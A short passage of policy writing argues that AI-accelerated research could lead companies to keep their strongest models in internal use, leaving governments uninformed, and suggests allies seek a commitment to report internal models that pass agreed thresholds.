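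Faster research would also make release a less important moment. A company whose best model was doing much of its research might keep that model to itself for months and sell a weaker one. Even a well-run process for discussing releases could then leave ministers unaware of the most powerful system in the country. If allies can get only one new commitment from Washington and the companies, a promise to report when a model in internal use passes an agreed threshold would probably be worth more than a longer review before release.
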